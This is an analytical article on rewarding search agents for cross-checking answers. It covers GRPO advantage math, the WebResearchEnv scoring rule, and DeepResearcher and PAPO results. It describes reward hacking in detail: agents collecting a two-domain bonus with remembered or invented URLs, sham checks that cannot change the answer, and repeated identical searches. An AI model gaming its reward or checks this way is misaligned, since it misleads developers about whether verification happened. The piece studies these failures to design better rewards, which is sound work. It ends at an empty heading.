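# Rewarding AI agents for cross-checking answers: genuine verification or extra tool calls

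## How search agents are trained, and what counts as corroboration

A search agent is a language model that can send requests to outside services, such as a search engine, a web page reader or a database, before it answers a question. Each request is a tool call. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Some developers also want the agent to confirm its answer in a second source, and a few have added a corroboration bonus to the score for making extra calls or citing more than one site. This bonus is easy to compute, but it is much harder to tell whether an extra call checks anything.

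### The agent loop

Earlier systems used retrieval-augmented generation, in which they fetched documents once and wrote an answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this design with search agents, which decide over several steps when to search, how to word the query and how to use the results. In the formal account in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an agent can either produce text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, or take a tool action, which fetches new information or alters something. The agent can be rewarded when the task ends, or in smaller amounts for progress along the way.

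Much of the later work starts from the recipe in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They connected small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, mostly with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. In each rollout, or complete attempt at a question, the model writes some reasoning and then a query between two marker tags. At the closing tag, the surrounding software pauses generation, runs the query and adds the top three passages to the model's context. The model can then reason and search again until it writes an answer between answer tags or reaches its limit of four actions.

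A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, so there is no separate reward for searching, tidy formatting or confirming anything. The training update covers only the words the model wrote, since the model did not choose the retrieved text. When Jin and colleagues included the retrieved text in the update, average accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.343 instead of 0.431. One-shot retrieval with a model of the same size scored 0.304. The number of searches per question rose during training although the reward had no term for searching, presumably because a search that finds the answer makes a score of 1 more likely.

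An all-or-nothing score can hold back training when correct answers are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters under three rewards: exact match, an F1 score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, and F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for a well-formed answer. After equal training, exact match came last with all three random seeds, averaging 0.271 against 0.305 and 0.307. They suggest, but did not measure directly, that most attempts at a question scored zero under exact match, leaving few differences between attempts for the training algorithm to learn from.

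### Rewards relative to the group

The algorithm in question is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which many search agents now use. For each question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives each rollout a group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the second search in a correct rollout found the answer, a pointless third search gets the same credit.

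Suppose now that every rollout in the group makes a second call and collects a bonus $b$. The mean rises by $b$, each $r_i$ rises by $b$, and the standard deviation stays where it was:

$$\frac{(r_i + b) - (\text{mean} + b)}{\text{std}} = A_i$$

If every rollout in a group earns the corroboration bonus, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. If the rollouts are also all right or all wrong, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that implementations then set the advantage to zero, either by adding a small constant to the denominator or by skipping the group. The bonus therefore affects training only when some rollouts in a group earn it and others do not. Once the agent routinely makes a second call, the bonus can still maintain the habit, because an occasional rollout that omits the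 call will score below its group. But it cannot improve the second call, because careful and careless checks earn the same amount.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small bonus count as much as a large one. If five rollouts all give wrong answers and two of them earn a bonus of 0.1 for making a second call, the mean reward is 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.049. The two callers then get an advantage of +1.22 and the other three get −0.82. A bonus of 0.01 would produce the same advantages, and so would five right answers. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the size of the shaping coefficient cancels in any group where every rollout fails, provided that the shaping term outweighs the other differences within the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that questions with nearly unanimous results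 have a small standard deviation and so produce large advantages.

In a mixed group, the bonus works more as its designer would expect. If one correct rollout made two calls (reward 1.1), another correct one made a single call (1.0), one wrong rollout made two calls (0.1) and two wrong ones made a single call each (0), the advantages are roughly +1.32, +1.12, −0.68 and −0.88. The sign depends on whether the answer is correct, and the second call changes the size only slightly. So a bonus one tenth the size of the reward for a correct answer has about a tenth of the influence on questions of middling difficulty, but all of it on questions that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong.

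Some training methods discard questions on which the sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, does this to avoid wasting computation on groups of answers that provide no training signal, and *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to search agents for the same reason. If the reward includes a bonus, a filter based only on correctness would also discard groups in which the bonus is the only training signal.

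### Reward shaping and reward hacking

Reward shaping adds terms to the outcome reward to encourage or discourage behaviour along the way. Search agents have been trained this way from early on. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes R1-Searcher, whose first training phase rewarded only correct formatting and the use of search, and whose second phase added answer quality. The survey also describes rewards that penalise unnecessary searches or encourage informative intermediate steps. This approach is reasonable because an agent that almost never answers correctly learns little from a score that is almost always zero.

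The risk is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider, rewarding it for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away. The rider went round in circles near the starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a hypothetical robot footballer that is rewarded for reaching the ball, which can make touching the ball worth more than scoring.

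In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 with an F1 reward, and training collapsed. Missing and wrong answers both scored zero, and the model increasingly gave no answer. They fixed this with reward shaping, subtracting 0.1 when a rollout contained no search and another 0.1 when it contained no answer. The larger model's average exact-match accuracy rose from 0.391 to 0.429, slightly above the 0.422 achieved with the exact-match reward. This shows that rewarding actions can work, but these penalties only encourage the model to search at least once and don't reward a second search.

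Jayadas and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they gave well-formed answers a minimum reward of 0.1. At the first measurement, the model trained with that minimum had an average reward of 0.113, against 0.072 for the model trained on plain F1, but the two were equally accurate. Judging by training reward alone would have wrongly suggested that the first model was answering better.

There is a kind of shaping that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an extra reward $F$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, of the form

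$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action, $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards, and $\Phi$ is a potential, a number attached to each state. Under any shaping of this form, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and the reverse. The proof rests on a cancellation, which *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a robotics paper, writes out in full. Summed along a whole attempt, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the agent does. In the bicycle case a potential would have charged the rider for moving away from the goal as much as it paid for moving closer, and a circle would have earned nothing.

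A bonus for making two calls does not have this form. Suppose the potential is zero until the agent has made two calls and $b$ afterward, with no discounting. Potential-based shaping would add $b$ to the reward at the second call and subtract it at the end of the rollout, because the theorem requires the final state to have a potential of zero. A corroboration bonus is never subtracted, so the total added reward differs between rollouts on the same question depending on whether the agent made two calls, and the guarantee no longer holds.

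The bonus can therefore change which behaviour is optimal. For example, if one search gives the right answer 80% of the time, and a second search lowers that to 76% because it sometimes brings in a misleading passage, the outcome reward alone favours one search. With a bonus of 0.1 for the second call, the expected rewards are 0.80 for one search and 0.86 for two, so an agent that maximises its reward searches twice and is right less often. Ng and colleagues also showed that for any form of shaping that is not potential-based, there is some task in which it makes a worse policy optimal. Not every two-call bonus does harm, since on a task where the second search raises accuracy, the bonus and the outcome reward both favour searching twice.

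Under GRPO, potential-based shaping has no effect when the algorithm compares the total reward of each rollout. Every rollout on a question receives the same extra amount, so subtracting the group average removes it. Any bonus on the rollout total that does change training is therefore not potential-based, and the theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Some implementations instead normalise the reward step by step. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* points out that a shaping term with a small total can still dominate the updates in those implementations.

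### Genuine verification and sham checks

A further call is genuine verification if its result could change the agent's answer or the agent's confidence in it. A sham check satisfies the reward rule, but its result has no influence on the answer. A check that confirms the answer may still have been worth making, because a different result would have led to a different answer. Counting how often answers change after a second call would miss these checks.

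Two transcripts that Jin and colleagues print show the difference. In one, the question asks for the birthplace, city and state, of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The agent's first search identifies the singer as Britney Spears, and its second finds a passage saying she was born in McComb, Mississippi. The agent then searches for the location of McComb, Mississippi, and reads that it is a city in Pike County. Jin and colleagues describe this third search as self-verification that reinforces the agent's confidence. But an article about the town could not have contradicted the claim about Spears, as a second biography could have. The agent got no bonus for the third search, so the search was merely unnecessary. If there had been a bonus for it, the agent would have been rewarded for checking its answer without having done so.

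The other question is which profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow share. After its first search, the agent lists Jericho as a wrestler, musician, author and actor, and after later ones it lists Barlow as a singer, songwriter, musician and record producer. Its fourth search looks up only Jericho's profession and returns a page that opens with the same four occupations. This search could have overturned the answer, because the two lists would no longer have overlapped if the page had left out "musician".

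Even so, the second transcript does not establish that the agent would have reacted to a different page. Corroboration requires both a result that could contradict the answer and an agent that would respond if it did. Reading a log can settle whether the result could contradict the answer, but testing the agent's response requires an intervention, such as altering the retrieved text and seeing whether the answer changes. The training method Proof-of-Use targets tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns reward through well-formed calls while its reasoning ignores what they return.

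A second search isn't always a check, either. A question that links two facts may need two searches to assemble an answer. Questions that need only one fact are a better test, and on them Xu and colleagues compared agents trained with different algorithms. One agent averaged 1.96 searches per question and another 1.02, and both were right 52.0% of the time. The comparison shows that an agent can learn to search twice, without any bonus for doing so, and be no more accurate than one that searches once. Because the two agents are different models, it doesn't show what would happen if the first one skipped its second search.

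### What a second source is worth

An agent may read a second source carefully and still learn nothing from it if that source merely repeats the first. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and a source that is right 80% of the time gives the answer yes, the agent should be 80% confident in yes. Suppose a second source, equally reliable and with independent errors, also gives yes. The probability that both sources give yes is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the correct answer is yes, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is no. The agent's confidence should therefore rise to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

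If the second source copied the first, it was bound to agree, so confidence stays at 80%. If it copies half the time and otherwise reaches its answer independently, the probability that both are right becomes 0.72, the probability that both give the same wrong answer becomes 0.12, and confidence is about 86%.

| Second source | Chance that it agrees with the first | Confidence if it agrees | Confidence if it disagrees |
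|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 94% | 50% |
| Copies half the time | 84% | 86% | 50% |
| Always copies | 100% | 80% | never happens |

The last column connects independence to verification. A copy cannot contradict the original, so consulting it could not have changed the agent's answer, however carefully the agent read it. This is common on the web, where one agency report can appear on dozens of sites. A document's evidence root is the original source of its claim, and documents that share a root count as one source. Cross-Source Evidence Grounding, a training method, tries to reward independent sources for this reason. A bonus based on the number of web addresses gives the same reward for every row of the table.

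The same numbers also provide the best argument for a bonus. Under an exact-match reward, an agent that consults one source is right 80% of the time. If it consults two independent sources and guesses when they disagree, it is right 94% of the time when they agree (68% of cases) and 50% of the time when they disagree (32%), which again averages 80%. The second call gives the agent a better idea of how confident to be, but the outcome reward gives it no credit for that. Accuracy rises, to 89.6%, only if the agent consults a third independent source when the first two disagree. In training, the agent has to happen on that whole sequence before the outcome reward reinforces any part of it. A bonus for the second call could teach it the first step, or it could teach it to collect the bonus and ignore disagreement. Each reward should therefore be judged by whether the extra calls it produces could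 change the answer.

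## A bonus for citing two websites: the Hermes web research environment

*WebResearchEnv*, by the GitHub user jackx707, is a training environment for Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant from Nous Research. A training environment is a program that gives an agent questions, runs its attempts and scores them. This one has one of the simplest corroboration bonuses, adding 0.1 to the score if the answer links to two different websites. The scoring rule is short enough that we can work out exactly which behaviour it rewards.

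No training results for this environment appear to be public, so how agents behave after training on it is unknown. jackx707 gives none with the code, which dates from April 2026, and Nous Research's *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation* does not include it in its list of training environments. The project has probably dropped it, because by June 2026 the folder of environments was missing from the directory listing in Nous Research's *Architecture*. But Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Atropos Environments*, a guide to writing new environments, also recommends the same three weights, with optional bonuses on top and the total limited to the range from 0 to 1.

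### How the score works

The questions come from FRAMES, a Google benchmark whose questions each require several linked facts. The instructions tell the agent to search at least two sources and to cite them. It has up to 15 turns, where a turn is one response from the model, containing either tool calls or the final answer. The score is

$$R = \min(1,\; 0.6\,C + 0.2\,T + 0.2\,E + 0.1\,D)$$

$C$ is a correctness score from 0 to 1, which a language model assigns by comparing the answer with a reference answer. $T$ is 1 if the agent called a web tool at least once, and $D$ is 1 if the answer contains URLs from at least two domains. $E$ measures efficiency. It is 1 for up to five turns, then falls by 0.08 per turn to 0.60 at ten turns. From the eleventh turn, the deduction is 0.12 for every turn after the fifth, so $E$ drops to 0.28 at eleven turns and reaches zero at fourteen.

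| Behaviour | Score without two domains | Score with two domains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, searched, up to 5 turns | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, searched, 10 turns | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Correct, searched, 11 turns | 0.856 | 0.956 |
| Correct, from memory, no search | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, searched, up to 5 turns | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, from memory, no search | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A correct answer within five turns already scores 1.0, so the ceiling removes the whole bonus. For a correct answer in six to ten turns, the bonus offsets the efficiency penalty and the ceiling removes the rest. A correct answer earns the full 0.1 only if the agent took more than ten turns or never searched, while a wrong answer always earns it. The ceiling therefore has nearly the opposite effect of a gated bonus, which an agent earns only if its answer is correct.

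Hermes trains with GRPO, according to Nous Research's *RL Training*, and the default group in this environment has four rollouts. If all four are correct within five turns, all score 1.0 and the links have no effect on training. If all four search and answer incorrectly, but two include links, those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. These are the same advantages that two correct and two incorrect answers would get without links.

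In practice, a wrong answer could also earn a little for correctness, since the scale allows 0.1 for one that is on the right topic. After weighting, that adds only 0.06, less than the links add. By default, the same model that wrote the answer also marks it, which is a weakness in the marking.

The Hermes framework also lets developers use the environment to collect examples for supervised training, where the scores themselves matter more. If a developer kept every rollout that scored at least 0.9, the training data would include answers written from memory with two links attached, and the model would learn to imitate them.

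### What earns the bonus

The program finds domains by searching the final answer for web addresses, and it does not check them against the record of tool calls. An agent can therefore earn the bonus with addresses that it remembers or invents, or with two addresses copied from one page of search results without opening either. A correct answer from memory reaches 0.9 this way, because the agent loses 0.2 for not searching and gains 0.1 for including two links.

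The rule also misses some real corroboration. An agent gets no bonus if it reads two independent reports and credits both publishers by name without links, or if it finds two separate studies hosted on the same site. Yet the English and French editions of Wikipedia count as two sites because their addresses begin differently. Even one home page can count twice if the agent writes its address once with a comma directly after it and once without, because the program treats the comma as part of the domain.

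There is still a reasonable case for rewarding links, since they let a reader check the answer. An agent that learns to find two sites might also later learn to notice when they disagree, but it would have to open the sites to do that, and the bonus doesn't require it to.

The reward for using a tool is just as loose and twice as large. One web search earns the full 0.2, regardless of the query or the results. A wrong answer with one search and two links therefore scores 0.5, with 0.2 for the search, 0.1 for the links and 0.2 for being quick.

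The efficiency term in the code counts turns, although jackx707 describes its thresholds as numbers of tool calls. In the Hermes framework, one turn can contain several tool calls, all of which run before the model responds again. A model that makes ten searches in one turn and then answers has used two turns and receives no penalty, while one that makes five searches in separate turns and then answers has used six and loses 0.016.

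Counting turns makes sense if the aim is to limit delay, and it means that querying two sources at once uses only one turn. It also favours searches that the agent plans before seeing any results, though the most useful check often depends on the first result. For example, after reading that a bridge opened in 1932, the agent might look for a source that gives another year. That search needs a separate turn, while a batch of similar queries sent at the start does not, even if the agent reads only the first result.

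A developer would have trouble noticing any of this in the training logs. The program logs the average bonus before applying the ceiling, so the logged average would be 0.1 even if every answer were correct within five turns and the bonus had changed no scores. None of the logged figures shows whether the agent opened the pages it cited.

### Genuine check, sham check or no check

A simple model shows what a bonus like this can achieve in general. Suppose an agent has an answer and can make a genuine check, make a sham check or stop. Let $g$ be the amount by which a genuine check raises the expected outcome reward, $b$ the bonus, and $c_v$ and $c_s$ the costs of the genuine and sham checks in efficiency penalties. A sham check brings no gain in outcome reward. Relative to stopping, the three choices pay:

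$$\text{genuine: } g + b - c_v \qquad \text{sham: } b - c_s \qquad \text{none: } 0$$

Subtracting the sham payoff from the genuine one gives

$$(g + b - c_v) - (b - c_s) = g - (c_v - c_s)$$

A genuine check and a sham check earn the same bonus, so the bonus can make checking more attractive than stopping but doesn't affect which kind of check is better for the agent. However large the bonus is, the genuine check is better only if the gain in outcome reward exceeds what the agent loses by doing the check properly.

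WebResearchEnv suggests realistic values for these quantities. If a genuine check raises accuracy by three percentage points, and correctness has a weight of 0.6, the check adds 0.018 to the reward. Each turn from the sixth to the tenth reduces the reward by 0.016, so a genuine check that takes three turns loses about 0.05, and a sham check consisting of one search loses about 0.02. With a bonus of 0.1, the net reward is 0.068 for the genuine check and 0.080 for the sham check, so an agent that maximises its reward makes the sham check. Without the bonus, the net rewards are −0.032 and −0.020, so the agent stops without checking, which means the bonus only leads it to add a useless check. Raising the bonus to 1.0 would increase the net rewards to 0.968 and 0.980, with the sham check still ahead by 0.012.

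The outcome changes if a genuine check is worth more:

| Accuracy gained by a genuine check | $g$ | Best choice without a bonus | Best choice with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.018 | No check | Sham (0.080 against 0.068) |
| 6.7 points | 0.040 | No check | Genuine (0.090 against 0.080) |
| 10 points | 0.060 | Genuine | Genuine (0.110 against 0.080) |

The middle row is the case a designer hopes for: the check is worth slightly less than it costs, and the bonus makes up the difference. This happens only when $g$ lies between $c_v - c_s$ and $c_v$, here between 0.03 and 0.05. The width of that range is $c_s$, the cost of a sham check. If $c_s$ is zero, the range disappears, and a bonus that both kinds of check earn can never turn an agent that doesn't check into one that checks properly. When a sham check only requires typing two addresses into an answer, $c_s$ is at or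 near zero.

The model assumes that training finds the behaviour with the highest expected reward, and this assumption favours the genuine check. An agent that attaches two links to a wrong answer receives the bonus every time. A genuine check that adds three points of accuracy helps on only about three questions in a hundred, and with groups of four rollouts that benefit would be hard to detect against ordinary variation in the answers. Training could therefore settle on the sham check even where the genuine one has a slightly higher expected reward.

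### How the ceiling changes the result

WebResearchEnv also departs from the model by giving right and wrong answers different bonuses, so the bonus does not cancel exactly. Within five turns, a correct answer without links scores 0.6 more than a wrong one without links. When both include links, the difference is only 0.5, because the wrong answer gains 0.1 while the correct one already has the maximum score. A check that raises accuracy by three percentage points therefore adds 0.015 to the expected reward, instead of the 0.018 it would add without the bonus. The agent still gains from checking, since extra turns carry no penalty at this stage.

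After the fifth turn, the ceiling has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time after five turns and could raise this to 83% by spending three more turns on a check. If it never includes links, the check lowers its expected score from 0.880 to 0.850. If it always includes them, the check raises its expected score from 0.900 to about 0.907, because the bonus offsets the penalty on correct answers and the extra turns lower the score only when the answer is wrong. In this case the bonus makes a genuine check worthwhile, since the agent would score 0.900 if it added two links without checking and 0.890 if it added them and wasted three turns.

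However, it does so only by waiving the efficiency penalty, which a designer could do directly by raising the five-turn allowance in the configuration. With a ten-turn allowance and no bonus, the same check would raise the expected score from 0.880 to 0.898, a gain of 0.018 instead of 0.007, and wrong answers would no longer earn anything for their links.

A designer who keeps the bonus has to set the ceiling carefully. If the ceiling were 1.1, a correct answer within five turns would keep its full bonus, and the difference in reward between right and wrong answers would return to 0.6. But the penalty on correct answers would also return, and the check in this example would again lose more reward than it gained.

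### Making the genuine check win

One remedy is to raise $g$ by training on questions whose first source is often wrong. If the first source is wrong 20% of the time and a check corrects half of those errors, accuracy rises by ten points and $g$ is 0.06. Under the assumptions above, a genuine check then increases the net reward even without a bonus. FRAMES is not designed for this, since a second search on its multi-fact questions often just supplies a missing fact.

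The scoring must also be able to detect the correction. jackx707 includes ten spare questions for when FRAMES is unavailable, and some ask for figures that go out of date, such as a central bank's current interest rate or the market value of the Russian company Yandex. A second source would be especially useful for these. But for four of the ten, the reference answer omits the figure or version number that the question asks for and contains only advice to verify it. The grading model then has no reference figure to compare with the agent's, so an outdated figure could earn the same mark as a current one. On such questions $g$ could be close to zero however good the check was.

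The other remedy is to make the bonus depend on something that a sham check fails. Suppose a genuine check passes some test with probability $r$ and a sham check passes it with probability $q$, and the agent earns the bonus only by passing. The genuine check now beats the sham check when

$$g + (r - q)\,b > c_v - c_s$$

The bonus no longer cancels, and the test doesn't have to be very good. With the earlier numbers, $r - q$ has to exceed 0.12, so a test that passes every genuine check needs to catch only a little over 12% of the sham ones. A larger bonus would lower this threshold, to 0.06 for a bonus of 0.2.

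WebResearchEnv's scoring function has access to the information needed for a better test. It receives the full history of the rollout, including every tool call, and Nous Research also gives scoring functions access to the web tools, so the function could reopen the cited pages. Comparing the cited links with the pages the agent opened would catch invented addresses. An agent faking a check would also have to make at least one page request, although it could open both pages in one turn and ignore them.

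Testing whether the second page supports the answer may do little to separate genuine checks from sham ones. Suppose the second page always states the right answer, and the agent is right 80% of the time without reading the page and 83% of the time if it reads it. Sham checks then pass the test 80% of the time and genuine checks 83%. That difference is 0.03, but it would have to be at least 0.12 for the agent to prefer genuine checks. With these numbers, the agent gets a reward of 0.060 for a sham check and 0.051 for a genuine one. Most sham checks pass because most of the agent's answers were already right. To tell the two apart, the test would have to detect whether the agent would have answered differently if the page had said something else.

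## DeepResearcher: cross-checking that no reward term asked for

Agents sometimes look for a second source even when the reward has no term for doing so. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent that did this after training on an ordinary outcome reward. If this behavior is common and the checks are genuine, a corroboration bonus may be unnecessary.

### Training on the live web

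Zheng and colleagues released DeepResearcher in April 2025. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO on live web searches instead of a stored copy of Wikipedia. At each training step, the model attempted each of 256 questions 16 times, with up to ten tool calls per attempt. One tool searches the web and returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and the other opens chosen pages and returns the relevant parts.

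The reward is the F1 score of the answer, or −1 if the output is badly formed. It has no term for citing sources or making tool calls, and extra calls within the limit don't lower the reward. The instructions ask for "deep research" but don't mention cross-checking. They tell the agent to search when what it has read is insufficient or irrelevant, which if anything discourages searching again after it has found an answer.

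The 80,000 training questions come from four public datasets, and three quarters of them require several linked facts. Zheng and colleagues had the model answer each candidate question ten times without search, and dropped the question if any answer was right. They also removed questions whose answers change over time, such as who currently runs Apple. Removing these makes scoring more reliable, but it also excludes questions on which a second source could have corrected an outdated first one.

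GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in the final evaluation. The table gives the percentage it marked correct on three of the seven benchmarks:

| Agent | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with web tools | 39.6 | 17.6 | 36.8 |
| Search-R1 (trained from a base model) | 60.0 | 47.9 | 57.6 |
| R1-Searcher | 52.3 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| DeepResearcher, trained on a local collection | 46.3 | 27.5 | 46.4 |
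| DeepResearcher | 61.9 | 66.6 | 72.8 |

DeepResearcher had the highest score on all seven benchmarks at the time, and its largest lead over the next best trained agent was 7.2 points, on Bamboogle. Zheng and colleagues credit the live web, since a version of DeepResearcher trained on a local collection did much worse. But Search-R1 also trained on a local collection and did far better than that version, so something else probably lowered its scores too. None of these scores measures how much cross-checking contributed.

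Over about 34 training steps, the F1 score rose from 0.375 to around 0.55. The average number of tool calls also rose at every level of difficulty, within a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.5. By the end, it was still rising for questions that link four facts but had levelled off for easier ones. These averages don't show how often the agent checked an answer, because looking up a single fact can take two calls, one to search and one to open a page. Zheng and colleagues also read the growing length of the responses as a sign of double-checking, but longer responses don't necessarily mean more checking either.

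### The cross-validation transcript

The evidence for cross-validation is a single transcript. In it, the agent has to determine which of two filmmakers, Herschell Gordon Lewis or Leah Meyerhoff, is considered a pioneer. The agent sends one query about each. It reads that Lewis was a pioneer of gory horror films, finds no such description of Meyerhoff, and concludes that the answer seems to be Lewis. It then writes that it will "narrow down the exact reason why he is considered a pioneer" and sends two more queries, both about Lewis. The results include a New York Times obituary with "a Pioneer of Gore Cinema" in its headline, and the agent answers Lewis.

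Zheng and colleagues call this validating the result from different sources. The agent found a second publisher that supports its answer, which has some value. But it assumed the answer in both new queries, and a page about Lewis was unlikely to show that Meyerhoff was the better choice. The agent had ruled Meyerhoff out only because its first results did not describe her as a pioneer. Searching for her again in different words would have been a stronger test.

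Zheng and colleagues did not count how often the agent cross-checked or whether a check ever changed an answer. They write that cross-checking makes answers more reliable, but they did not compare accuracy with and without it. They also attribute the behavior to training without showing how the model behaved beforehand. They had run an untrained model with web tools as a baseline, so they could have counted the checks in its transcripts for comparison.

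In another DeepResearcher transcript, the agent sends the query "oil production of Luanda" in two consecutive calls. The second search could not have given it new information, because the training software stores search results for a period such as seven days and returns the same results for an identical query.

### Why an outcome reward can favour checking

When the first results are wrong, an agent that searches again can earn a higher outcome reward. In a third transcript, the question is where the father of Djedefhor, an ancient Egyptian prince, was buried. The first results are mostly about Denethor, a father in *The Lord of the Rings*. The agent notices, rewrites its query, finds that the father was Khufu and correctly answers the Great Pyramid of Giza. It probably would not have earned the reward if it had stopped after the first search.

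The same incentive applies when the first answer looks plausible. Let $p$ be the probability that the first answer is right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that a check corrects, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils, for example by turning up a misleading page. The check changes the probability of a correct final answer by

$$g = (1-p)\,c - p\,d$$

Suppose a check corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. The last column of the table gives the chance that 16 rollouts without a check would all be right:

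| First answer right | Accuracy gained by checking | All 16 rollouts right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +10.8 points | 0.03% |
| 80% | +4.4 points | 2.8% |
| 95% | −0.4 points | 44% |
| 99% | −1.7 points | 85% |

On easy questions there are few errors to correct, so even a small risk of making a right answer wrong can outweigh the benefit of checking. A check that never did so would gain only 1.5 points at 95% accuracy, compared with 12 points at 60%. GRPO further weakens the incentive to cross-check, since groups in which every answer is correct provide no training signal. DeepResearcher therefore helped preserve the incentive by dropping questions the model could answer from memory.

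DeepResearcher has no efficiency penalty to discourage sham checks, so a habit of repeating searches could survive training simply because it costs nothing.

Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen checks that the agent already makes in some rollouts. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that untrained search agents rarely look beyond claims that several of their first results repeat. If an agent checks in 1% of its rollouts, only about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a check, and in many of those the check won't change the score. *EchoSpec* therefore fine-tunes the agent on demonstrations of verification before reinforcement learning begins.

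### When the number of searches falls

An outcome reward can also reduce searching. Jayadas and colleagues trained their 0.8-billion-parameter model without penalizing tool calls. In the longest runs, the average number of calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 with the plain F1 reward, and from 6.5 to 4.3 when well-formed answers also received a minimum reward. With the exact-match reward, the average barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.2.

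They suspect that a limit of 8,192 tokens per rollout acted as a hidden efficiency penalty. At the start, more than 60% of rollouts hit the limit, and those rollouts almost never produced an answer that could score. An agent with an F1 reward gains by finishing sooner, since even a partly correct answer earns something. Under exact match, a wrong answer and an unfinished rollout both score zero, so the agent has less reason to stop. At the end of the longest exact-match run, whose agent searched the most, 36% of rollouts still hit the limit, compared with about 1% in the two F1 runs. They did not test this explanation by changing the limit, though it fits the training logs.

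DeepResearcher and the smaller model both learned from F1 scores, but DeepResearcher made more calls as training went on and the smaller model made fewer. DeepResearcher had started with fewer calls, and the two finished with broadly similar averages. How the number of calls changes during training therefore depends partly on how much the model searched to begin with.

Jayadas and colleagues also found that, among rollouts that produced an answer, accuracy peaked at two searches under all three rewards. Harder questions tend to need more searches, so this doesn't show that a third search reduces accuracy. In seven of the nine runs, saved versions of the model that made more calls were more accurate. The researchers did not separate searches that checked an answer from searches that looked for a missing fact.

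### Counting checks in mathematics

*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) counts checks directly, reporting the share of transcripts in which a search agent validates results across several sources and cites evidence. Across several models and three web benchmarks, this behaviour was closely tied to success. But that may be because more capable models are better both at checking and at everything else.

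*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards on the same model, which makes the cause clearer, although the work was on mathematics and used no tools. One version of the model learned only from whether its answers were correct. The other also received a process reward from a separate judge model, which scored the reasoning in each correct solution 0, 0.5 or 1. The method computes one advantage from correctness and another from the judge's scores among the correct solutions, then adds the two.

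On OlympiadBench competition problems that both versions solved, the version with the process reward included explicit verification steps in 47.7% of its responses, compared with 22.7% for the other. In one example, both find that $x = 9$ solves $\log_2(\log_2(2x-2)) = 2$. The version trained on outcomes stops there, while the other puts 9 back into the equation and confirms that the left side equals 2. A wrong value of $x$ would have failed this check, whereas DeepResearcher's extra queries about Lewis could hardly have contradicted its answer.

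The judge's instructions call for correct, clearly demonstrated steps and don't mention verification. Tan and colleagues think verification spread because solutions that include it get higher scores. Some evidence comes from 332 correct solutions the model wrote before training. The judge gave an average of 0.88 to the 113 solutions with a verification phrase and 0.84 to the rest, and human markers gave 0.86 and 0.83. The gap is small and might exist because solutions with a check are better in other ways, but GRPO can magnify small differences within a group. About a third of these solutions already contained a check, so training could reinforce something the model already did.

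The process reward also continued to provide a training signal on easy problems. With the outcome reward alone, the share of samples that provided no signal rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved. With the process reward, it stayed around 44% because correct solutions could still receive different scores.

The version with the process reward was more accurate overall, with a best score of 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 46.3% for the other version. The verification counts can't explain that difference, since they cover only problems that both versions solved. Verification may have helped on the other problems, but Tan and colleagues did not test the model with its verification steps removed.

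One test replaced the judge's score with the length of the solution, again only among correct solutions, to see whether any reward for extra effort would work as well. Accuracy reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%, below the 43.0% of outcome training at the same point. Rewarding quantity was therefore unsafe even when only correct answers could earn the reward, and a bonus that counts tool calls may carry the same risk under the same restriction.

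### When a check leaves the answer unchanged

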